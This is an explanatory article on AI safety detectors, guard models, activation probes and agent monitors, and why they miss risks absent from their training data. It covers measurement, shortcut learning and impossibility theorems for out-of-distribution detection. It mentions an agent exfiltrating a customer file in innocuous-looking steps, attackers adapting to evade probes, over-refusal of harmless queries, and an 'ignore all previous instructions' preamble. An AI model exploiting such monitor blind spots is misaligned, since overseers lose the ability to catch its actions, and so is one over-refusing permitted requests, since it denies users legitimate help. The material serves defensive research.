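# Narrow AI risk detectors and risks absent from their training data

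## What is a narrow risk detector, and how can a risk be absent from its training data?

A narrow risk detector is a machine-learning model trained to flag a fixed set of dangers. Companies that offer chatbots run such detectors alongside the large language model to flag requests for help with weapons or fraud. Other detectors flag photographs that are probably fake, or signs of particular diseases on chest X-rays. A detector learns what to treat as dangerous from the examples its makers supply. An unseen risk is one that was missing from those examples or appeared in them only in a different form. The detector may still catch such a risk because it resembles something in the training data, or it may miss the risk without any outward sign. The people who rely on the detector usually cannot tell in advance which will happen.

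### How developers build a detector

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Meta made an early detector from a large language model. The team first wrote a taxonomy, the list of risk categories that the detector should recognise. It had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. For each category, they added guidelines for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable text. Written definitions like these make up a detector's policy. The team called their taxonomy a sample, since the industry had no standard one, and did not intend it to cover every risk.

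To build a set of labelled examples, the Meta team took the opening messages from conversations that the AI company Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, generated replies with a Llama model, and asked in-house specialists to sort the results into the six categories or mark them safe. Of the 13,997 messages with replies in the finished set, 7,228 were labelled safe, 3,915 criminal planning, and 89 suicide and self-harm. About a quarter of the data went into the evaluation set, so a category in the taxonomy could have fewer than 70 training messages.

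Later teams use other language models for much of the labelling. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Reflection with 14 categories, including biological weapons, fraud and privacy violations. Its training data included 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models. On a sample that people also labelled, the jury's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators for 88% of user requests and 83% of replies. The harmless examples need as much care as the harmful ones, because a detector can otherwise learn to react to alarming words. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a detector for breaches of Chinese financial rules and paired each forbidden query with a harmless near-copy. For example, they paired "How to fabricate financial statements" with "How to identify fabricated financial statements".

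Training then adjusts the model until its scores on the examples come close to the labels. Iris Content Guard gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per category. The developer picks a threshold, and the detector flags any message with a score above it. At the default threshold of 0.5, Iris Content Guard flagged 11.6% of the safe requests in its makers' test. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests, it caught 78.6% of the harmful ones. With a limit of 10%, it caught 88.6%. The right setting depends on how many false alarms the reviewers can work through.

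Detectors also differ in what they take as input. A guard model is a separate model that labels the messages to or from a language model as safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by further training a general-purpose model, called the base model (for Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2). *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes products that place a guard model before the language model, after it, or both.

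A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe takes little extra computation to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini. Those probes cover only one danger, assistance with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which covers the same danger and was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of agent activity.

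An agent monitor tracks an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. *AgentDoG* (2026) argued that existing guard models do not account for the risks agents bring, and introduced a monitor that judges an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps. Its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), evaluates the entire trajectory and also identifies the risk factors that make a trajectory unsafe.

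### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. It flags 16 of the harmful messages and 49 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, is 16/20 = 80%.
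- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 16/65 = 24.6%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, is 49/980 = 5%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.246 × 0.80 / (0.246 + 0.80) = 0.376, or 37.6%.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on harmful cases (80%) and on harmless cases (95%), is 87.5%. Chance is 50%.

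The detector wrongly flags only one harmless message in twenty, but its precision looks poor because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1. Precision falls further as harmful messages get rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and the false-positive rate is 1%. The system would block about 100 queries for every malicious one it caught. In the paper's own test set, by contrast, more than half of the inputs were unsafe, because testers at Bloomberg had set out to provoke the system. On that set, four detectors in their default configuration reached a precision of 88% or more while finding at most 22% of the unsafe inputs. Precision and F1 figures are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different shares of harmful content.

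Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse guide. It is 94.7% in the example, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 98%. Suppose the 16 messages the detector caught all belong to categories in the taxonomy, and the four it missed are all leaks of personal data, which the taxonomy leaves out. Recall is then 100% on the listed harms and zero on the leaks, yet catching every leak would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. Missing the leaks lowers overall recall and balanced accuracy much more, but only if the test includes leaks. A tester who draws the harmful cases from the same taxonomy as the training data will have only the 16 and will report a recall of 100%.

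Published averages can hide weak results on particular risks. At the 5% setting, Iris Content Guard caught 88.3% of harmful requests about coercive control of another person but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Its makers scored it on the 14 of their benchmark's 15 harm categories that match the detector's own list. They also ran it on four public sets of requests, once in full and once without the items whose labels conflicted with their policy. Of the 891 requests they removed, 792 were labeled harmful. Ovalle and colleagues report a mean F1 of 81.6% on the full sets and 94.1% on the filtered ones. The filtered figure is the fairer measure of how well the detector applies its own policy, but the full-set figure is more relevant to a customer worried about the sort of request among those 792.

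### Four ways in which a risk can be absent

Sometimes a risk is absent because nobody defined a category for it. *GSPR* (2025) gives the example of academic integrity policies. A university may forbid students to have a chatbot write their coursework, but a guard model built around weapons and hate has no category for that. Similarly, none of Llama Guard's six original categories covers personal data. When Gehrmann and colleagues ran it on 701 inputs that their annotators had marked as violations involving personally identifiable information, it flagged 1% of them, even counting flags under any category.

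A risk can also be absent from the training data when its category is in the taxonomy but the examples come from other fields. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the query "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and hiding one misleads anyone who relies on the valuation. Most taxonomies include this kind of deception, but a model that learned about deception from scam letters would find little in the query that resembles them. The paper's medical example asks how to give a patient an intravenous feeding solution as an enema, which reads like routine nursing to anyone without the training to see the danger. Gehrmann and colleagues measured the effect on harms that general detectors do list, such as violence, illegal weapons and self-harm. Llama Guard 3, a later version, has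 a published F1 of 0.94 on its own test set but scored 0.34 on these harms in the Bloomberg data. The two definitions of the category differ somewhat, but they judge that this explains little of the drop.

Missing categories and unfamiliar fields often occur together. Dou and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 75.6% on general safety benchmarks for user queries and 23.9% on their financial queries. Some of those financial queries concern money laundering, which can fall under crime in a general taxonomy. Others concern foreign-exchange rules or deficient paperwork, which such a taxonomy hardly covers. The financial test set is also in Chinese, so the language difference may account for part of the gap.

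A familiar kind of harm can also be absent from the training data when it comes from a new source. For example, a detector of faked photographs learns from the output of image generators that existed when its makers collected their data. When a new generator appears that leaves different traces in the pixels, the training data contains none of its images, even if it includes thousands of other fakes. Engineers call such material out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different source or population than the training data.

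The harm may also lie in a sequence longer than the detector reads. An agent might open a customer file, compress it and send the archive to an outside address. Each step is ordinary office work, and only a monitor that sees all three can detect the theft. The same goes for a long conversation in which a chatbot gradually reinforces a user's delusion. The way training sets are built often excludes such cases. Inan and colleagues kept only the first message of each conversation, so no example in that set showed harm building up over several exchanges. Kramár and colleagues left long inputs out of training because including them raised the expense more than tenfold, and found that existing probe designs trained on short inputs then did badly on long ones.

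A detector can still catch a risk that was absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a held-out category test, which removed four randomly chosen risk topics from training and then scored the detector on them. Accuracy dropped notably only on copyright violations, where it fell to 62.2%. The other topics stayed in training, and some of them may be similar to the ones removed.

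A risk can be absent from the training data in any of these ways without anyone trying to evade the detector. For example, a customer might openly ask a bank's chatbot "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks American shares). A regulated firm may not be free to answer, but nearly all the detectors that Gehrmann and colleagues tried let the question through. Choi and colleagues present the haircut query as an attack, but a dishonest analyst might put it to a colleague in the same words. In deliberate evasion, a person who knows or suspects that a detector is present takes a harmful request that the detector could otherwise recognise, and rewords or encodes it until its score falls below the threshold. Evasion calls for different remedies; Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

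### What an unflagged result can mean

When a detector raises no flag, it can mean that the detector checked for a risk and found none, or that it never checked for that risk. In the worked example, 935 messages pass. Four of them leak personal data, but they get the same label as the 931 harmless ones.

In some detectors the ambiguity is deliberate. Inan and colleagues wanted users to be able to switch categories on and off, so they trained Llama Guard to judge a text only by the categories in its instructions. In some training examples they deleted the violated category from the instructions and changed the label to "safe". Llama Guard's "safe" label is therefore meant to indicate only that the text breaks none of the listed rules. Artificial Analysis used the same convention in a policy it wrote for one pair of guard models. The policy lists nine kinds of violation, then gives a definition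 of safe that begins "anything else".

Even a user who reads the written policy cannot be sure that the detector applied those rules and no others. *LPG* (2026) tested three models that receive a policy along with the text. When the researchers withheld the whole policy, the models defaulted to "safe" and F1 fell from between 27% and 57% to below 6%. They then deleted only the rule that an unsafe text had broken, which made "safe" the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for this work, did so in 36%. It mostly kept flagging violations of the deleted rule, presumably because of what it learned in training.

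Separate scores for each category make a low result slightly less ambiguous. If Iris Content Guard gives a message 14 low scores, users can at least see that it checked for those 14 kinds of harm, but the output has no entry for a fifteenth. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to verify that the categories cover their needs, but users can do this only for harms they have already thought of.

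## Why does a detector label an unseen risk as safe?

### "Safe" is whatever the categories leave over

Developers define a closed set of harmful categories and count a text as safe if it falls under none of them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) states this rule for a model that scores a chatbot's replies against a list of forbidden categories. The label is "unsafe" if the conversation violates at least one category on the list, and "safe" otherwise. Iris Content Guard applies the same rule to its 14 scores and passes a message if all of them are low.

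The taxonomy also limits which training examples exist. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose training texts were generated category by category. The paper argues that a coarse instruction yields a few stereotyped examples, so the data can't cover harms in finer detail than the taxonomy does. A harm without a subcategory may then have neither a label nor an example. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes another guard model, states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment's policy and makes no claim about harm in general. However, the model's yes-or-no verdict does not include that qualification.

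A catch-all category does not fully solve the problem of unseen risks, because it also needs training examples, and those can only show harms that someone has already collected. *GLiGuard* (2026) has such a category, called "Other", for emerging harms and harms specific to one deployment. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, the detector had training examples for a similar "Others" category and reached an F1 of 79.8% on it, the second-lowest of 14 categories.

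A detector with a closed label set won't necessarily pass an unseen harm, because it may put the harm in the wrong harm category. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from several taxonomies and asked models whether unsafe prompts fell inside or outside those that remained. Gemini 2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force the prompts into the remaining categories. A filter that only has to flag unsafe prompts would still stop a prompt misclassified this way. Whether a detector makes this mistake depends on the score it gives the unseen harm, which depends on what it learned to react to.

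### Features that never vary get no weight

Take a detector for weapons requests that looks at two features of a text. Feature 1, x₁, is 1 if the text contains weapons wording and 0 if it does not. Feature 2, x₂, does the same for fraud wording. The detector is a logistic model: it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the result z into a score between 0 and 1:

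score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6x₁ + 0x₂ − 3

The training data consisted of weapons requests and plain, harmless texts. A weapons request has z = 3 and scores 0.95. A plain text has z = −3 and scores 0.05. A fraud request also has z = −3 and scores 0.05, because the detector cannot distinguish it from a plain text.

For each example, training changes a feature's weight in proportion to the error on that example multiplied by the feature's value. Fraud wording has the value 0 in every training text, so none of the examples change its weight. The usual penalty on large weights then pulls that weight from its starting value to zero. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) derives the same result for very wide neural networks, under an approximation that treats them as linear. It shows that, with such a penalty, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, so a feature absent from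 all the examples has a weight of zero.

A detector can give little weight even to a feature that occurs in its training data. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a class in which every example contains one distinguishing feature and only some contain a second. The network learns the common feature first. Once it classifies the examples correctly using that feature, its errors are small, so further training adds little weight to the rarer one. The trained network will not confidently classify a sample that has only the rarer feature. If some of the weapons requests also ask for forged export papers, for example, the detector can label them from the weapons wording alone and will learn little about forgery.

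A large network learns its own features, so it will rarely represent a fraud request exactly as it represents a plain text. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that, on eight datasets of images and text, networks' outputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier is roughly the share of each label in the training data. The internal signal from an unfamiliar input tended to shrink as it passed through the layers, so the biases determined the output, much as the −3 does for the fraud request.

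The value of that constant affects whether a detector labels an unseen risk as safe. About 48% of the messages in Llama Guard's data were harmful, so a single harmfulness score trained on them might drift towards 0.5. A separate score for suicide and self-harm, a category with only 89 messages, would drift towards 0.006. These predictions are extrapolated from other kinds of classifier, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool a network. A fraud request in everyday English may also be too ordinary for the effect to apply.

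### Harmful examples can serve as negatives

Suppose the developer adds fraud requests to the training data, labelled "not weapons". Fraud wording then appears only in examples with a negative label, so its weight falls below zero, say to −2. The fraud request now scores 0.007.

| Text | x₁ | x₂ | Score, fraud weight 0 | Score, fraud weight −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
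| Plain text | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fraud request | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Fraud request with some weapons wording | 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

A score of 0.007 is a correct answer to the question "Is this a weapons request?", and the detector now gives that answer with more confidence. It is a mistake to read the score as "safe", because the detector now gives a fraud request a lower score than a harmless text.

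Developers use such negatives deliberately. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model from Mistral AI that receives a text and a yes/no question about it. The developers paired texts that violate one category with questions about categories the texts do not violate, and labelled these pairs "no". For example, a message that suggests setting a house on fire while the occupants sleep gets "yes" for physical violence and "no" for a neighbouring category. Without these pairs, the model could learn to answer "yes" to any question about an unpleasant text. The developers also paired harmful texts with general questions such as "Is this message unsafe?", labelled "yes", so the training also includes a broader judgement. On a test with 52 separately designed categories, the model reached an F1 of 91.3%. However, an operator who asks only about ten named harms and clears every text that gets ten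 "no" answers still has a closed label set.

When Llama Guard's makers deleted the category a training text violated, they relabelled the text "safe" rather than just "not this category". Jiang and colleagues point out that these examples show how removing a rule can make an unsafe text safe, but not how adding one can make a safe text unsafe. They had a language model propose an additional category that a conversation would violate, then added it and changed the label from "safe" to "unsafe". In their experiments, this made the model's scores better calibrated. Someone still has to write the new rule at the time of use for the model to benefit.

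Training on examples of one harm can also lower a detector's scores for other harms. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one labelled type of anomaly. In data on the misuse of radio spectrum, adding one type raised recall on that type and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but recall on two dissimilar types fell by more than 50%. When the added anomaly looked very different from the normal data, recall on the other types hardly fell. The loss of recall on unseen types therefore depends on which labelled examples the developer has, and a detector trained on some dangers can be worse at detecting others than one trained only on normal data.

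### How Iris Content Guard handles negatives

Ovalle and colleagues gave Iris Content Guard 14 independent scores, one for each category, so that a high score for fraud would not force the others down. They used records labelled safe as negative examples in all 14 categories. Harmful records needed more care because harms overlap and the labels do not list every category that a record might violate. For example, a request for help with a scam may also count as illegal activity without being labelled as such. If training treated the missing label as a "no", the model would learn to give low illegal-activity scores to text that should score high.

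The team therefore gave each harmful record at most one explicit negative label, which they call a "far zero", in a category unrelated to its own. The scam request might be labelled positive for fraud and negative for biological weapons. The team left all other categories out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so the record did not affect their scores. They also capped each category's far zeros at its number of positives, to keep rare categories from drifting towards low scores.

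The finished detector mostly flags harms under the correct category. At the 5% setting, the score for the correct category alone caught 75.3% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for all 14 scores. The gap was wider for overlapping categories, such as illegal activities, where the figures were 66.4% and 76.4%. These results reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the masking.

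The recipe addresses confusion among the 14 categories, but it doesn't improve detection of harms outside them and may make it worse. The language models that labelled the records applied the company's own policy. Under that policy, a text that is harmful in some other way counts as safe, which makes it a negative example for every category. Such texts are common in public safety datasets, some of which supplied training data. When the makers filtered four public test sets, using two language models to find conflicts with the policy, they removed 31% of the requests labelled harmful.

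One of those sets, HarmBench, has 239 requests, all labelled harmful, and the filter removed 100 of them. Because the set has no safe items to flag by mistake, the published F1 scores are enough to calculate recall. Iris Content Guard caught 138 of the 139 requests that its policy covers and about 13 of the 100 that it does not. Shieldstral, given the same policy in writing, caught about 129 of the covered requests and 29 of the others. The company that wrote the policy intended a low count on those 100, but a customer who wanted them stopped would find that Iris Content Guard let about 87 through.

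### The threshold cuts off weak signals

An unseen harm may still slightly resemble a known one. The fraud request in the last row of the table has some weapons wording and scores 0.35 with a fraud weight of 0. A threshold of 0.3 would catch it, but would also flag a museum's note on antique pistols with the same amount of weapons wording, so a developer who wants few false alarms will set the threshold higher. With a fraud weight of −2, the request scores 0.07, and hardly any practical threshold would catch it.

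The usual procedure for setting a threshold does not account for unseen harms. In the formal description by Ye and colleagues, developers choose an acceptable false-positive rate, score a sample of normal data, and set the threshold so that only that share of the sample scores above it. The threshold therefore depends on the scores the detector gives to harmless texts. Harmful examples are used only afterwards, to measure recall.

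A strict threshold can miss many harmful prompts even when the harms are familiar. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested a publicly available nine-billion-parameter safety classifier. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 94% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 30% of the harmful ones. Ovalle and colleagues saw a similar drop in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model they prompted with their policy. It caught 87.3% of harmful requests with a false-positive limit of 10%, but 46.6% with a limit of 5%, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. A harm absent from training will usually produce a weaker signal than these, so a strict threshold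 is more likely to miss it.

### Many rules fit the same training data

In the first version of the weapons detector, the training data didn't require the fraud weight to be zero. Each training text would get the same score whether the weight was 6, 0 or −2, and so would each test text from the same source, because none of them contains fraud wording. A fraud request would score 0.95, 0.05 or 0.007, respectively. The weight was zero because training penalized large weights, which developers do for reasons unrelated to fraud.

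D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and work with health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights. The models performed similarly on ordinary tests but differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviour. A developer who retrains a detector on the same data could therefore get the same test score but a detector that misses different risks.

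A related problem is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, and a test with the same layout could not have revealed this. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

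Some shortcuts arise because using the wrong rule improves a model's fit to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that fits such data well will use the ink, so retraining with a new seed won't remove the shortcut. When several rules fit the data equally well, the fault can change from one training run to the next.

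Text also contains shortcuts. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one widely used collection all end with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in another mostly do not. A rule that checked only the final punctuation would have separated the two almost perfectly, so he removed that punctuation before fitting anything. Alarming vocabulary is harder to remove. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) pairs each of 150 harmful queries with a harmless one that keeps the sensitive words. A language model trained to refuse by a standard method refused 98.67% of the harmful queries and 94.67% of the harmless ones. Training designed to break the link between sensitive words and refusal reduced refusals of the harmless queries to 32.67%, while refusals of the harmful ones barely changed, at 98.00%.

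That model was a chatbot refusing requests, but guard models make similar errors. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* found that its model flagged harmless requests when they followed a preamble such as "ignore all previous instructions." How often such errors occur depends on the training set. The largest model in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* wrongly flagged 22% of harmless prompts containing words like "kill" when trained on one public dataset, and 1.6% when trained on another. The version with the 22% error rate had an F1 of 87.5% on its own dataset's test set, so that test did not reveal the problem.

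These experiments measure false alarms. For unseen risks, the worry is the opposite error, where a detector misses a harmful text because it lacks the expected words. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this kind of error in a toy experiment with coloured digits. Red digits and the digit one counted as normal, and everything else counted as an anomaly. All the anomalies in the classifier's training data were blue, so the rule "blue digits are anomalies" fitted that data as well as the intended rule did. The classifier then did poorly on anomalies in other colours, such as a cyan five or a yellow eight.

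### A pretrained model already represents many harms

The two-feature detector overstates the problem in that its weapons and fraud features have nothing in common. Most guard models and probes start from a pretrained language model. If that model has an internal feature for something like intent to harm, weapons and fraud requests may both activate it.

Suppose the weapons detector has such a feature, x₃, which is 1 for both kinds of request and 0 for plain text. In the original training data, x₃ always appears with weapons wording, and the penalty on large weights splits the weight of 6 evenly between the two. A weapons request still scores 0.95, but a fraud request now has z = 3 − 3 = 0 and scores 0.5, even though the detector has never been trained on one. Whether the fraud request gets flagged depends on the threshold.

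Two studies give evidence that language models have features of this kind. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The 55 directions in the model's activations lay in a space of far fewer dimensions, so the kinds of harm share much of their representation. Llorente-Saguer fitted a single direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models, some of which had received no safety training. On test data that included three collections left out of the fitting, the directions caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average while flagging 1% of harmless ones. The prompts were all single, cleanly formatted requests in English. No category of harm was deliberately held back, so the new collections tested transfer to new sources, not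 specifically to new kinds of harm. Probes can also pick up things other than harm.

The held-out category test of the lightweight guardrail addresses the question more directly. F1 on fraud, one of the four topics removed from training, fell only from 89.9% to 88.9%. It fell much more on copyright violations, plausibly because a request to reproduce a protected text involves no violence or deceit and so has less in common with the harms that stayed in training.

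Building a detector can also discard part of what the base model represented. To reduce the computation needed to run Iris Content Guard, Ovalle and colleagues kept the first 18 of 32 layers. Simple probes predicted violations of the 14 categories better at that depth than after the last layer. Within most of those layers, they kept the half of the "experts" (specialised blocks that each process only some of the text) that were used most on a sample of the training data. If the base model relied on the discarded experts to represent some unlisted harm, neither selection step would have revealed the loss.

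## What can be proved about detecting what was not in the training data?

The weapons detector's training data did not determine how it should score a fraud request. A short argument shows that every detector has this problem, whatever its design and however much data it learned from.

### Two worlds with identical training data

Suppose the training data contain no examples from a region U of possible inputs. Every input in U is harmful in world A and harmless in world B, and the worlds are otherwise identical. A developer would therefore collect the same training data in both worlds and build the same detector.

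Let f be the share of inputs in U that the detector flags. In world A, every unflagged input is a miss, so the miss rate on U (1 minus recall) is 1 − f. In world B, every flagged input is a false alarm, so the false-positive rate on U is f. Therefore:

miss rate in A + false-positive rate in B = (1 − f) + f = 1

A detector that flags 30% of U misses 70% of the harms in world A and raises false alarms on 30% of the inputs in world B. Lowering the threshold raises f, which reduces misses in A but increases false alarms in B by the same amount, so the two rates still sum to 1. If training involves chance, the same result holds with f averaged over training runs. The lowest error rate a developer can guarantee in both worlds is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

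More examples from outside U do not help. Neither do unlabelled examples from inside U, because the same inputs occur in both worlds and only their labels differ. The harm done depends on how much traffic falls in U. If 2% of messages do, the detector's overall error rates in the two worlds add up to at least two percentage points. To do better, the developer needs some reason to think that one world is more likely than the other, and the labelled examples cannot provide it.

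### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A developer might settle for a detector that only flags inputs unlike its training data and passes them to a person. Most of the relevant theorems concern this task, called out-of-distribution detection, and it has no general solution either. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that for any such detector, and any fixed distribution of familiar inputs, there is a distribution of unfamiliar inputs on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Intuitively, if the detector accepts any inputs as familiar, the unfamiliar ones might be exactly the kind it accepts.

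Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out when a learner can succeed. Their theorems need a few symbols:

- D_in is the distribution of familiar inputs. The learner gets n labelled examples from it.
- D_out is the distribution of unfamiliar inputs. The learner gets no examples from it.
- α is the share of unfamiliar inputs among those the detector meets in use. The learner does not know it.
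- h is a rule that gives each input one of K familiar labels or the extra label "unfamiliar". For a risk detector, K could be 2, with the labels "listed risk" and "harmless".
- H is the set of rules from which the learner chooses.
- E_in(h) and E_out(h) are the average errors of h on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Its overall error is E_α(h) = (1 − α) E_in(h) + α E_out(h).

Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs (D_in, D_out) if, as n grows, some algorithm's average overall error approaches the lowest that H allows. The same rate has to hold for every pair in the collection.

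Fang and colleagues show that this requires the following condition for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

lowest E_α(h) = (1 − α) × lowest E_in(h) + α × lowest E_out(h)

The right-hand side allows one rule for familiar inputs and another for unfamiliar ones, while the left-hand side requires a single rule for both. The two sides are equal only if some rule comes as close as one likes to the best result on both kinds of input. In the proof, the learner is given neither unfamiliar inputs nor the value of α, so its choice of rule cannot depend on α, and its expected error plotted against α is a straight line. If that error approaches the lowest possible value at every α, the lowest possible value must also follow a straight line, which is what the condition states.

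Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can violate the condition. Suppose "Should I buy SPY today?" appears in the training data as harmless chat, and the same words later reach a bank's chatbot that is not allowed to answer them. The right-hand side is 0, because one rule makes no error on the familiar version by accepting the question and another makes no error on the new version by flagging it. But any single rule gets one of the two versions wrong, so if this were the only input, the left-hand side would be the smaller of α and 1 − α. Fang and colleagues use a similar one-point example to prove that detection is not learnable when the collection includes every possible pair. The proof requires only that H contain two rules that disagree about whether some input is familiar.

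The problem remains even when overlap is ruled out. The second impossibility theorem uses the VC dimension of H, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in H can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner succeeds with enough data, but it does not guarantee this here. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each rule accepts one interval and flags everything else. The VC dimension is 2, because no interval can accept 3 and 7 while flagging 5. If 3 and 7 are familiar and 5 is unfamiliar, some interval accepts both familiar inputs and some interval flags the unfamiliar one, but none does both, so the condition fails. The general proof shows that such a pattern exists for any H with a finite VC dimension, provided that H can flag any single input and its rules can accept an unlimited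 number of inputs. Standard neural networks generally meet these requirements when the set of possible inputs is infinite.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, treat the same task as learning from positive examples alone, where the positives are the familiar inputs. The closure of a sample is the set of inputs accepted by every rule that fits the sample. If the rules are intervals and the sample is 3, 4 and 7, the closure is all the numbers from 3 to 7. The number 8 is outside the closure, so it may or may not be familiar. They prove that a learner that must pick its rule from H can succeed only if H has a finite VC dimension. For every sample, there must also be a list of fitting rules, of limited length, in which only a small share of the rules accept any given input outside the closure. A learner that picks from this list at random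 will then rarely accept a particular unfamiliar input.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a set of rules for which the existence of a learner that doesn't use randomness can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. This does not affect text filters, because there are only countably many finite texts, and the paper gives an ordinary mathematical test of learnability for countable sets of inputs.

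Fang and colleagues also identify situations in which detection can be learned. If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a large enough network can learn the task, because its training data eventually include nearly all the familiar inputs it is likely to receive, and it can flag the rest. Texts of limited length are finite in number, but ten word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 already allow 10^50 combinations. Detection can also be learned if familiar and unfamiliar inputs together fill the space fairly evenly and a rule of limited complexity separates them perfectly. A lack of familiar examples in one region is then evidence that inputs there are unfamiliar. With a few fixed datasets, success depends on whether each dataset has one rule that is close to the best both for that dataset and for every unfamiliar distribution that might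 accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a single algorithm to work in all these situations.

### How many examples would be enough?

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two definitions of success. In uniform learning, a number of examples fixed in advance, N(ε, δ), is enough for every pair in the collection. It depends only on the accepted excess error, ε, and the accepted chance of failure, δ. In non-uniform learning, the learner must still eventually stop with an equally good rule, but the number of examples may also depend on the pair, so a developer cannot know beforehand how much data to collect.

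The No Free Lunch theorem, a classic result on the limits of learning without assumptions, can be extended to this task. The proof is an averaged version of the two-worlds argument. Suppose someone claims that N examples are enough. Take 3N inputs, choose 2N of them at random as familiar, and let the other N be unfamiliar. After N examples, the learner has seen at most half of the familiar inputs and cannot tell the rest from the unfamiliar ones. If it accepts everything it has not seen, it gets every unfamiliar input wrong, so its error is α, the share of traffic that is unfamiliar. If it flags everything it has not seen, it gets at least half of the familiar inputs wrong, so its error is at least (1 − α)/2. No learner can guarantee an error below the smaller of these two values. When α is less than a third, the smaller value is α, which is also the error of a detector that never flags anything.

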